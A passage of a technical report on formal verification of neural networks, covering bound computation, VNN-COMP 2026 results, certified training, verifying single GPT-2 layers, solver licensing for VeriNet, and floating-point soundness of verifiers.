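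The matrix also takes time to process, because passing it through a linear layer takes about as much computation as running that layer once per column. In this example, ESIP therefore needs as much computation as about 43,000 ordinary runs.

Backward substitution needs less memory. Suppose the 40,000 earlier neurons form five layers of 8,000. To bound the 8,192 neurons, the program starts with one row of coefficients for each and works back one layer at a time. It never holds more than about 8,192 × 8,000 coefficients, or 0.26 GB, and it can process the rows in smaller groups if that is too much. But backward substitution isn't necessarily faster, because the program must repeat the backward pass for every hidden layer. It can skip neurons that interval bounds already prove stable, which saves some of this work.

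A program can also save memory by discarding detail. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that limiting the number of error terms in a zonotope improves efficiency but reduces precision. In ESIP, the program could add up each neuron's 40,000 errors and keep only the totals, but then errors from the same source could no longer cancel in later layers.

### How looseness builds up

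A larger input set makes more ReLUs unstable and increases the error of each. If a ReLU's input ranges from c − w to c + w, its error is 0 when w is at most |c| and (w² − c²)/(2w) for larger w. For c = 1, the error is 0 at w = 1, 0.75 at w = 2 and 1.875 at w = 4.

Errors compound with depth because each one widens the ranges of later neurons, which makes their errors larger. One example is a network that only rotates a point whose coordinates both start in [−1, 1]. Each layer turns the point by 45° around the origin. Between rotations, the network passes each coordinate v through two ReLUs as ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v), which equals v.

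Rotation never moves a point farther from the origin, so after 20 layers both coordinates are still in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic, however, encloses the rotated square in a new upright square at each layer, with sides √2 times as long, so after 20 layers its bounds are [−1,024, 1,024]. ESIP does no better here, because each pair of ReLUs adds an error of up to half the current bound in either direction. Better slopes can tighten such bounds, but not beyond the convex relaxation barrier.

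### The number of splits

Splitting can remove this looseness, but each additional level of splits can double the number of branches. If every path needs 20 splits, there are about a million final branches, and a program that bounds 1,000 branches per second can process them in under 18 minutes. If every path needs 30 splits, the same program needs more than 12 days. Each branch also takes longer to bound on a larger network.

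The number of splits depends on how the network computes its function, not only on the function itself. Suppose the input z of a ReLU always lies in [1, 3], so the neuron is stable and outputs z. Another network could compute the same value as

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

with two unstable ReLUs. The Relusplitter benchmark destabilises neurons in this general way. On its 120 queries, which include some with the original networks, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 in 2026 and PyRAT settled 94. SuperSimple, which never splits, settled 52.

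A verifier can reduce the number of branches by discarding parts of them. In 2025, α,β-CROWN's developers added Clip-and-Verify, a technique that removes the part of a branch where the bounds already prove the condition. For example, if an output must be positive and its lower bound is x − 0.2 for x in [0, 1], only the inputs from 0 to 0.2 still need checking. According to the developers' description, reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, the technique cut both the problem size and the running time by more than 50% on queries about the stability of control systems.

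### Why the parameter count misleads

The largest network in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 queries cover changes to as little as a single pixel and as much as all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers in the competition have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, about 2,000 times fewer. Yet α,β-CROWN settled all the VGG-16 queries but only 61.5% of the transformer queries. The table compares these and three other benchmarks, using results from Ladner and colleagues.

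| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

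(ACT, which reported all 200 transformer queries safe, took only about a second on many of them.)

A query that changes one pixel leaves most of VGG-16 unaffected. Each neuron in the first layer takes input from only 3 × 3 pixels, so the change can reach at most nine positions in each of the layer's 64 feature maps, or 576 of about 3.2 million neurons. The others keep fixed values and need no formulas or error terms. About 90% of VGG-16's parameters are in the three fully connected layers at the end. These weights take up memory but do not by themselves loosen the bounds.

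The running times are consistent with this. α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 26 seconds on each of 15 VGG-16 queries, and between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds on each of the other three, which probably change the most pixels. PyRAT and NeuralSAT settled only the 15 quick queries, and Vibecheck settled one more.

The transformer queries allow every pixel to change, and each attention layer needs several relaxations in a row. Bounds for a network this small are quick to compute, so the unsettled queries probably remain unsettled because of loose bounds and too many splits, not a lack of memory. The percentages are also lower because the benchmark leaves out the easiest queries.

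The drone benchmark uses the smallest network in the table, a controller for a simulated drone. For each query, a tool must prove that the controller keeps the drone stable throughout a region of possible states, rather than just in a small neighbourhood of one example. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the queries.

Network size matters much less for finding counterexamples, since this only requires running the network and computing its gradients. In the extended track, one network had about 1.2 million inputs, and four tools found counterexamples for all six of its queries.

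### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the correct class scores highest on each training image. Certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs for a box of inputs around each image, and adjusts the weights so that the correct class scores highest even in the worst case those bounds allow.

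This training tends to leave fewer unstable ReLUs. With interval bounds, an inactive ReLU has an output range of zero width, so making neurons inactive narrows the bounds. With symbolic bounds, every unstable ReLU adds an error that the training penalizes. The training also lowers accuracy, because the network has to respond less to small changes in the image, including useful ones.

Konstantin Kaulen, SuperSimple's developer, trained six classifiers that he included in a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark. He used MTL-IBP, a method that combines interval bounds with adversarial examples. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

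| Images and largest pixel change | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
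| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Good networks with ordinary training classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The networks trained for changes of 8/255 classify only about 57% correctly, but they caused far fewer timeouts than those trained for 2/255, even though each side of the input box was four times as long.

The wide network for 2/255 is more accurate than the standard one but was proved robust on a smaller share of images. The verifier, rather than the network, may be the cause. If every query that timed out were safe, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of the images and the standard one on 72.6%. Across all six networks, 2,994 queries timed out after a total of almost 35 days of computing. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for research on certified training.

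### Single layers of language models

Verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, as Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They found that sets carried through successive attention and feed-forward layers often become too large to support useful conclusions. They therefore verified single layers, mainly of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

Their queries concern tools for interpreting the model. At each layer, GPT-2 represents a token (a word or part of one) as a vector of 768 numbers, which are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates this vector into a few active features with readable labels, then reconstructs the vector from them. If the reconstruction is poor, the labels may not describe what the model computes.

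The property holds if, for every vector h in a given set, each entry of the autoencoder's reconstruction is within δ of the corresponding entry of h. Ladner and Althoff also verified transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward layer instead of reconstructing its input. For transcoders, the condition compares the transcoder's output with the layer's output.

The set for a layer is the convex hull of the vectors obtained by running the model on reworded sentences, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. The proof covers every vector in this region, but an untested wording could produce a vector outside it.

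At layer 1, they proved the property for a δ below 1, which is about how much the model's own vectors can change when a sentence is reworded. The proven δ was larger in later layers. Loose bounds don't fully explain this increase, since the largest differences that attacks found also grew.

Certified training helped here too. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 with bounds in its training objective reduced the proven δ by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the wording changed. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mostly to GPT-2, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of sentences when they replaced one word with a synonym.

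They also bounded the interpretation networks for single layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. None of these results proves anything about the text a model will produce.

One proposal for covering a whole model is to verify each block of layers separately, then check that each block's output set fits inside the next block's input box. The boxes are still too small for this. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box would have to be about five times as large. Enlarging a box also enlarges its block's output set, so the next box may have to grow as well.

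### Writing the condition for text

Even a verifier that could handle a full language model would need a precise query. For images, limiting how much each pixel can change defines a simple box of inputs that mostly show the same thing. Text has no comparable measure of how much a sentence can change while keeping its meaning.

The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP illustrate the usual workaround. The benchmark's developers generated many variations of a sentence and converted them into vectors with the language model Sentence-BERT. They then took the smallest 30-dimensional box containing these vectors. The verifier checks whether a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons assigns the whole box to the right class, but it does not check Sentence-BERT itself.

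Such a box contains points that correspond to no sentence, and it may exclude rewordings that the developers did not generate. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 of these queries and found counterexamples for 662. But each counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to a sentence that the classifier would get wrong.

Listing every allowed sentence quickly becomes impractical, since ten words with five options each give almost 10 million sentences. Ladner and Althoff describe avoiding this by taking the convex hull of each word's synonyms, but the hull again includes points that match no word. Dictionary synonyms can also change the meaning, because "culture", for example, has different synonyms in a laboratory and in an office.

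The output condition is harder still, because "the answer contains no dangerous instructions" is not a linear inequality in the scores for the next token. A chatbot also runs its network once for every token and feeds each chosen token back in, so a condition on the whole answer covers many connected runs. The property Ladner and Althoff proved avoids these difficulties by comparing two networks numerically, but someone still has to decide how small δ must be for the labels to be trustworthy.

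## Which solvers and licences do these tools need?

Running a verifier can require two licences, one for the verifier's own code and one for the solver it calls. VeriNet needs a solver for its linear programs, and its two public releases each use a different commercial solver. Both solvers have free editions that limit problem size, and queries on CIFAR-10 images can exceed these limits.

A tool's licence and its solver's licence are independent. DNNV, the common interface through which König ran VeriNet, has the permissive MIT licence, so companies can use and change its code. But Ecosyste.ms' *dnnv* entry shows that several of the verifiers DNNV installs call Gurobi, a commercial solver for which users have to get their own licence. Paying for a solver doesn't give a company any rights to the verifier's code.

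### VeriNet's releases

The older release uses the Gurobi solver. In the README for *VeriNet Open Source*, from Imperial's Verification of Autonomous Systems group (vas-group-imperial), the developers call this version outdated, say that nobody should use it for benchmarking, and point to a later repository. The older release covers only local robustness, and it hides any graphics processor from the program because Python's multiprocessing does not work well with CUDA, Nvidia's software for graphics processors.

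The later release of VeriNet uses Xpress, a solver from FICO. In their 2021 competition entry, which Bak and colleagues reproduce, Henriksen and Lomuscio state that large networks require an Xpress licence and that they plan to publish the release in late August of that year. VeriNet was the only one of the twelve entrants to use Xpress, while five used Gurobi.

By the 2022 competition, the public code was out of date again. The VeriNet entry in Müller and colleagues links to the later repository but describes the code there as an old version. Outsiders can therefore use nothing newer than the 2021 version.

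Even that may have become hard to obtain. On an older web page, the Verification of Autonomous Systems (VAS) group lists VeriNet among the open-source packages it actively maintains. But in July 2024, the group's GitHub profile showed only the older release, which suggests that the group had withdrawn the later one or made it private. Open-source licences normally allow commercial use, but a company should check the licence file in its own copy of VeriNet before relying on this.

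### The size caps

Gurobi and FICO's *Xpress Optimization License options* give the following terms for linear problems:

| Licence | Who can use it | Largest problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, size-limited | Anyone, for non-commercial use | 2,000 variables and 2,000 constraints |
| Gurobi, academic | Staff and students of degree-granting institutions | No limit |
| Gurobi, commercial trial | Companies evaluating the solver | No limit |
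| Xpress, Community | Anyone | 5,000 variables and constraints combined |
| Xpress, academic | Faculty and students | No limit |
| Xpress, evaluation | Companies evaluating the solver, for 60 days | No limit |
| Xpress, commercial | Anyone, under a contract | No limit |

Gurobi's free edition limits variables and constraints separately, while Xpress's limits their sum. A problem with 2,500 variables and 100 constraints is too large for Gurobi's free edition but fits Xpress's.

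VeriNet's original LP has one variable per network input, so a CIFAR-10 image needs 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 variables. That is too many for the size-limited Gurobi licence. The Xpress cap leaves room for 1,928 constraints. One constraint expresses the condition on the rival class, and each split adds another, so a branch would need more than 1,927 splits to exceed the cap.

The DEEPSPLIT encoding adds a variable for the error of each unstable ReLU. With n inputs, U unstable ReLUs and one constraint for the rival class, the LP fits the Xpress Community licence if

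n + U + 1 ≤ 5,000.

For CIFAR-10, this allows at most 1,927 unstable ReLUs. A query with 2,000 is too large, with a total of 5,073. The limits of the input box don't count towards the total if the program passes them to the solver as variable bounds.

Splitting a ReLU should not increase the total. It adds a constraint, but it also makes the neuron stable, so the program can drop its error variable. Backward substitution adds one more constraint on the output after the first split, which reduces the allowance to 1,926.

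The same calculation for other networks gives these limits on the number of unstable ReLUs before the first split:

| Network | Inputs | Limit with free Gurobi | Limit with free Xpress |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | All 300 ReLUs fit | All 300 ReLUs fit |
| Digit classifiers | 784 | 1,216 | 4,215 |
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | 3,072 | Too many inputs | 1,927 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 9,408 | Too many inputs | Too many inputs |

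Whether a query fits under the Xpress cap therefore depends on the input box as well as the network. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with 56,384 ReLUs from the 2020 experiments, the DEEPSPLIT encoding would exceed the cap once about 3.4% of the neurons were unstable. A query that fits when each pixel may change only slightly can exceed the cap for the same image if larger changes are allowed.

### A test under the free licence

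In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) tested α,β-CROWN on twelve networks. They used the free Community licence for VeriNet, and only eight of the twelve networks fitted within the licence's limits.

The total number of ReLUs does not explain which networks fitted. One with 55,460 ReLUs did, while another with 14,436 did not. A better guide is how many neurons remain after Zhong and colleagues simplify a network by deleting ReLUs that are always inactive and merging those that are always active. The eight networks that fitted had averages of 567 to 4,655 ReLUs left, and the other four had 6,495 to 7,607. (These counts include some merged stable neurons, so the numbers of unstable ones are lower.)

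This pattern suggests that the tested version used the DEEPSPLIT encoding. Zhong and colleagues, however, write that the number of inputs fixes the number of variables in VeriNet's constraints, which is true only of the older encoding. With that encoding, the digit classifier they had to leave out, which has 784 inputs, would have needed more than 4,000 constraints to exceed the cap.

When a problem is too large for its licence, Gurobi can stop with the error "Model too large for size-limited Gurobi license". Anyone comparing tools should check for this error, because recording it as a timeout makes the verifier look weaker than it is.

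### Academic, commercial and cloud use

A university researcher can avoid the caps with a free academic licence for either solver. The Xpress licence lasts a year and is renewable. Users must activate the Gurobi licence from their institution's network.

Companies have fewer options. Gurobi's size-limited licence excludes commercial use, so a company can't use it in production even for an ACAS Xu query that easily fits the cap. FICO offers its Community licence to everyone, explicitly including business analysts and solution developers, but the cap of 5,000 still applies. For larger networks, a company can test VeriNet with a trial solver licence, but then needs a commercial contract for the solver. It would also need permission to use VeriNet's own code.

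Rented machines are usually outside the university's network, which complicates licensing. According to DNNV's documentation, the machine that runs the verifier also needs an active Gurobi licence. Spreading 1,000 queries over 20 cloud machines therefore requires a licence that covers all 20 machines. Gurobi can also run on a remote server or in its own cloud service, with a different licence file.

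When VeriNet runs branches in parallel, each process makes its own LP calls, so even on a single machine the user has to check how many simultaneous solver sessions the licence allows.

The competition's organisers, who run all the tools on rented machines, require each team to supply a script that installs its tool and obtains any licence automatically. DNNV's developers avoid the licensing problem by leaving all the verifiers that depend on Gurobi out of their ready-made Docker image, a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run.

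### Old dependencies

DNNV includes a copy of VeriNet, which appears to be the older release. Its configuration files require specific library versions, including 1.4.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and 0.47.0 of Numba, which speeds up Python code. Fixed versions make old experiments easier to reproduce but can conflict with newer software on the same machine.

DNNV has aged too. It requires Python 3.7, 3.8 or 3.9, and its citation file dates version 0.6.0 to August 2022. Ecosyste.ms records one new issue and no proposed code changes in the year before its last update.

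Vehicle is a language for writing neural network specifications, and its developers keep notes on verifiers it could call. Their *Verifier Backends* lists VeriNet as "under consideration", with no continuous integration (automatic tests after each change to the code). The developers also found packaging problems in α,β-CROWN, which they rejected in April 2023 for limited compatibility and a lack of numbered versions, although it had won the two previous competitions.

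Simplifying the network before verification can help an older tool. Zhong and colleagues' method rewrites convolutional and residual networks as plain fully connected ones with the same outputs for every input in the box. In their example, three always-active hidden neurons feed two outputs, so the method replaces the three with two neurons, one per output.

VeriNet proved 81 queries on the original networks and 102 on the simplified ones. Of the 21 additional proofs, 18 came from two convolutional digit classifiers that VeriNet could not process in their original form. The other six networks added only three, although VeriNet ran faster on them. Simplifying the networks is unlikely to help much with the size cap, because it removes only stable neurons, which have no error variables in the LP.

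### Did development move to a company?

As of December 2026, SAIL, the Imperial laboratory behind VeriNet, does not list the tool on its *Software* page. The page lists Venus, the laboratory's verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and several older tools. The laboratory invites visitors to get in touch if they can't find a package.

Lomuscio founded Safe Intelligence, a company that checks AI models and makes them more robust. Its platform uses verification techniques developed in Imperial College London's Department of Computing, according to the university's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*. The page for Cichra's talk *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF* lists 2021, the year of DEEPSPLIT, as the company's founding year and Lomuscio as its chief technology officer.

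Neither source mentions VeriNet. Work on it plausibly continued at the company, especially as the 2022 version stayed private, but the company could have adopted the techniques without the code. H²V, one method in the company's published research, works differently from VeriNet. It checks robustness to rotation, scaling and translation by reducing the number of dimensions and then searching for extreme outputs with an optimisation method. The company reports using it on image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, though the method's guarantee holds only under specified conditions.

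### What the 2026 tools require

Ladner and colleagues summarise the external licences that each VNN-COMP 2026 entrant requires and reproduce a description of each tool by its developers. The summary and the descriptions sometimes disagree. The table lists the tools by final place.

| Tool | Organisers' summary | Developers' description |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Gurobi | Gurobi for certain benchmarks |
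| Vibecheck | None | Gurobi |
| PyRAT | Closed-source CEA licence | Same, free for academic research |
| NeuralSAT | Gurobi | Gurobi |
| NNV | MATLAB | MATLAB |
| CORA | MATLAB | MATLAB |
| Bright | None | Gurobi |
| n2v | None | None, fully open source |
| SuperSimple | None | None |
| ACT | Gurobi, optional | Gurobi, optional |
| nnenum | None | Gurobi, optional |
| SobolBox | None | None |
| Agate | None | None mentioned, full source on request |

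The developers' descriptions of Vibecheck and Bright are probably right. Vibecheck uses mixed-integer programming, and Bright can pass some branches to a mixed-integer solver. The difference for nnenum matters less because it can run without Gurobi.

If the descriptions are right, each of the top seven tools is closed source, needs MATLAB, or needs Gurobi for at least some of its work. The highest-ranked tool with none of these restrictions is n2v, in eighth place. It is a successor to NNV from the same university, and it doesn't need MATLAB because it is written in Python.

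NNV and CORA are written in MATLAB, a commercial programming environment, so a user needs MATLAB for every query. By contrast, a tool that calls Gurobi only for certain networks can still be useful without a Gurobi licence.

### Open-source solvers

HiGHS, GLPK and Cbc are open-source solvers with no licence caps on problem size. n2v sends linear programs to HiGHS in batches, and nnenum uses GLPK. nnenum already used GLPK when it got the highest score on ACAS Xu in the 2021 competition, so good results on small networks did not require a commercial solver.

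Open-source solvers can be much slower on harder problems. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) tests one verifier with three solvers on a digit classifier, for pixel changes of up to 0.1. The verifier performed best with Gurobi. It performed significantly worse with GLPK and timed out on almost 4% of the images. It also timed out on some images with Cbc, but still gave better lower and upper bounds on the network's error than earlier methods.

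The comparison used mixed-integer problems, which are harder than VeriNet's linear programs, and did not include HiGHS, so it is weak evidence of how VeriNet would perform with a current open-source solver. MIPVerify, the software package from the same research, allows any solver that its modelling library supports, and its documentation now recommends Gurobi or HiGHS.

In principle, VeriNet could use an open-source solver, because its LP contains only ordinary linear constraints. The developers have already switched solvers once, from Gurobi to Xpress. The main drawback would probably be lower speed, since VeriNet calls the solver in every branch. Suppose a query needs 100,000 LP calls spread evenly over 12 processor cores. The calls would take about 42 seconds in total at 5 milliseconds each, but 125 seconds with a solver that needs 15 milliseconds per call, which would exceed the 100-second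 limit of some competition benchmarks.

### Verifying without a solver

A verifier can also run mostly or entirely without an LP solver. OVAL, which competed in 2021, needed no external solver because it combined β-CROWN and similar bounds with splitting. α,β-CROWN can handle many networks the same way. Its developers listed Gurobi as necessary for four benchmarks in 2021. In 2022, they listed Gurobi for one benchmark and CPLEX, IBM's commercial solver, for another.

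SuperSimple needs no licence, but it never splits, so it leaves many harder queries undecided. Without a solver, α,β-CROWN would perform worse mainly on the smaller networks for which it uses mixed-integer programming. VeriNet would be affected more, because it relies on the LP for completeness.

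## How far can a "safe" verdict be trusted?

A "safe" verdict usually comes with no evidence that its user can check, so the user has to trust the verifier. An "unsafe" verdict is easier to check because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. Rounding errors or a bug in the verifier can make a "safe" verdict wrong. Even a correct verdict covers only the exact query that the verifier received.

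### Proofs in exact numbers, programs that round

The soundness proof for ESIP assumes exact real numbers. Verifiers and networks normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds away the rest. Single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but only every second one just above that. The sum

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴

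is therefore 0 in single precision, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In double precision, which uses 64 bits, it is 1. The order matters too, since (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 is 1 even in single precision.

Rounding inside the verifier can make a bound too tight. If the rival class can lead by 0.0000001 but the program computes an upper bound of −0.0000001, it wrongly reports "safe". The deployed network also rounds, so it can produce outputs that it would never produce in exact arithmetic. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would remove the verifier's own rounding errors but would not account for those in the deployed network.

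VeriNet also depends on an LP solver. Yang and colleagues warned in 2019 that a floating-point solver may report that a set of constraints has no solution when one exists. In VeriNet, this mistake would close a branch that could contain a counterexample. The opposite mistake is less serious, because VeriNet runs the real network on every input the solver returns.

Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledged in 2020 that VeriNet, Neurify and Marabou are not sound for floating-point arithmetic, whereas DeepPoly is. They knew of no case in which this had affected a robustness result.

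### Counterexamples to verified networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) found inputs that a trained network misclassified even though a complete verifier had certified the network as robust there. They concluded that a verifier must model the rounding in both the network's and the verifier's calculations, either accurately or conservatively.

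Zombori and colleagues, also in 2021, built a network that triggers numerical errors in a verifier's optimisation solver. *No Soundness in the Real World* repeated this attack in 2025. The attack fooled MIPVerify, MN-BaB and a version of DeepPoly that adds mixed-integer programming, but not DeepPoly alone or the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN. The paper did not test VeriNet, which relies on a solver and so could in principle have a similar weakness.

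The paper's own attacks exploit rounding in the deployed network. In them, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity altered a digit classifier so that its answers depend on the precision or order of its additions. One altered network, running in PyTorch on a GPU, classified 98.11% of images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% one at a time.

They then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images for each altered network. A verifier that accounts for every way the network might run should not prove any of these images robust. All ten configurations passed this test on the easiest order-dependent network but failed it on the hardest one and on the precision-dependent network.

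These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and none of the tested environments triggered the hardest one. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually small, so they matter mainly when the verified margin is also small. Users have more reason to worry if they don't trust the network's supplier.

### Rounding outward

A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the bounds always contain the exact result. DeepPoly, as implemented in ERAN, and PyRAT, when run on CPUs, use this method.

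Outward rounding does not always cover the deployed network, as an example in slides from Continental (2026), a partner in the Szeged research, shows. In double precision, adding 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in two different orders gives:

| Order | Computed result | Bounds with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

If the verifier uses the second order and the deployed network uses the first, the network's result lies outside the bounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval bounds cover the deployed result if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the network. But the order can depend on the hardware, software library and batch size, and can vary between runs. The Szeged researchers have since built two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, to handle different orders.

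A verifier could also widen its bounds enough to cover every order. When a program adds n numbers, the rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (sum of their absolute values),

where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. In the example this comes to about 2, which covers the difference between the two results. The allowance grows with the number of terms and carries over into later layers, so it can make the bounds too loose to prove a condition that holds by a small margin.

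Outward rounding also takes time. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) reports that PyRAT slows down because it keeps switching the processor's rounding mode. PyRAT loses its guarantee on graphics processors because PyTorch does not let programs choose the rounding mode on them. PyRAT's team chose a machine without a graphics processor for VNN-COMP 2025 but one with a graphics processor for 2026, so the guarantee may not apply to its 2026 results.

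### JET's preliminary tests

Tsao and Talbot built JET to provide outward rounding on graphics processors. JET passes intervals forward through the network and backward from the outputs that would violate the condition. For example, if a + b must be at least 3 and a is at most 1, then b must be at least 2. When the intervals are inconclusive, JET bisects the input box.

Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four verifiers on nine of the 100 queries in SAT-ReLU, a VNN-COMP benchmark that encodes logical formulas as networks. The benchmark's developer knows in advance which formulas have solutions, and therefore which queries have counterexamples. Each tool had five minutes per query, and Tsao and Talbot switched off all separate searches for counterexamples.

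| Tool | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU and GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

JET made no errors, but both its answers were counterexamples. The test therefore says little about how reliable its "safe" verdicts are.

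Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, although the test does not rule out bugs. SAT-ReLU is unusually sensitive to rounding because every input in a counterexample must be exactly 0 or 1 and one of the outputs must be exactly 0, so a tiny error can rule out a real counterexample. α,β-CROWN settled all 100 queries correctly in both 2025 and 2026 with its competition settings, which include attacks and mixed-integer programming.

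### Bugs and wrong results in competition

Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the program performs the wrong calculation. During their 2020 experiments, Henriksen and Lomuscio found a bug in Neurify that could have produced incorrect results for convolutional networks. Their paper contains the sign error in Lemma 1, and a program that followed the printed formula could report unsafe networks as safe.

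A disagreement between two tools can expose such errors. If one tool reports "safe" and another returns a counterexample, running the network on that input shows which tool is wrong, as *DelBugV* (2023) describes. The first tool is wrong if the input violates the condition; otherwise, the second is. DelBugV then looks for a smaller query that still triggers the error, because bugs are easier to find in small networks.

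VNN-COMP's organisers use the same test to decide which tools to penalise. A wrong answer loses as many points as 15 correct ones gain, so guessing "safe" raises a tool's score on average only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. But a wrong "safe" verdict gains points if no tool finds a counterexample.

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted wrong "safe" verdicts and missing or invalid counterexamples together as incorrect results. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. The other five tools had none. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, which probably explains most of its errors. The sentence classifiers accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 errors and 54 of nnenum's 58.

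### SoundnessBench

Most benchmarks can't reveal a wrong "safe" verdict on a hard query because nobody knows the correct answer. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solve this by training a network to misclassify certain inputs chosen in advance, while being correct and robust on most other inputs. This training makes the planted counterexamples hard for attacks to find, so a verifier has to rely on its bounds and splitting.

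The original benchmark has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. It includes fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. The researchers used it to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

In VNN-COMP 2025, every SoundnessBench query had a counterexample, as Kaulen and colleagues explain, so a "safe" verdict probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version has 60 queries on two simple networks, and only some of the queries contain planted counterexamples. The results were:

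| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple's gradient attack found none of the counterexamples, which suggests that they were hard to find. α,β-CROWN found the most, but its one penalty put it behind Vibecheck on this benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, so the result is not a fully independent test of that tool.

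Five tools each produced 14 proofs, probably on the same queries. If so, all eight of NeuralSAT's penalised answers were on queries with counterexamples, and some or all of those answers may have been wrong "safe" verdicts.

A clean result on SoundnessBench is useful but limited evidence that a verifier is sound. The benchmark's 2026 networks contain only linear layers, convolutions and ReLUs, so they can't reveal a bug in the verifier's code for attention or sigmoid.

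### Proof certificates

A verifier can also output a certificate, a record of its proof that a separate and much simpler program can check. For example, in the earlier network with h₁ and h₂ and the condition y ≥ −0.1, adding the two split constraints closes the branch where both neurons are active. The certificate for this branch can just record that addition. The checker can redo it with exact fractions, so the solver's rounding doesn't affect the check.

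A full certificate needs such an argument for every final branch, and the checker must confirm that the branches cover the whole input box. A proof with a million branches can therefore require a very large file and take a long time to check. If the verifier used relaxations, the certificate must justify those too.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues report in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* that existing proof-producing verifiers do not support abstraction, which many tools use to handle larger networks. Their framework produces one proof about a simplified network and another that the simplification is sound. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates for "safe" verdicts, but its organisers call this a long-term goal.

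Researchers can also check a verifier's bound rules before anyone uses them. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a language for writing such rules and a program that checks them. The researchers inserted random errors, such as replacing a plus with a minus or a lower bound with an upper one, and the program detected the unsound rules for every type of operation they tested, usually in less than a second for basic operations. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) proves that any rule that passes the check is sound for all networks within set size limits. A separate implementation of the rule could still have bugs.

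### Comparing bounds with sampled runs

ACT checks its computed bounds by running the network on sampled inputs. A value outside the bounds reveals an error. This test could, for example, catch a program that followed the misprinted Lemma 1.

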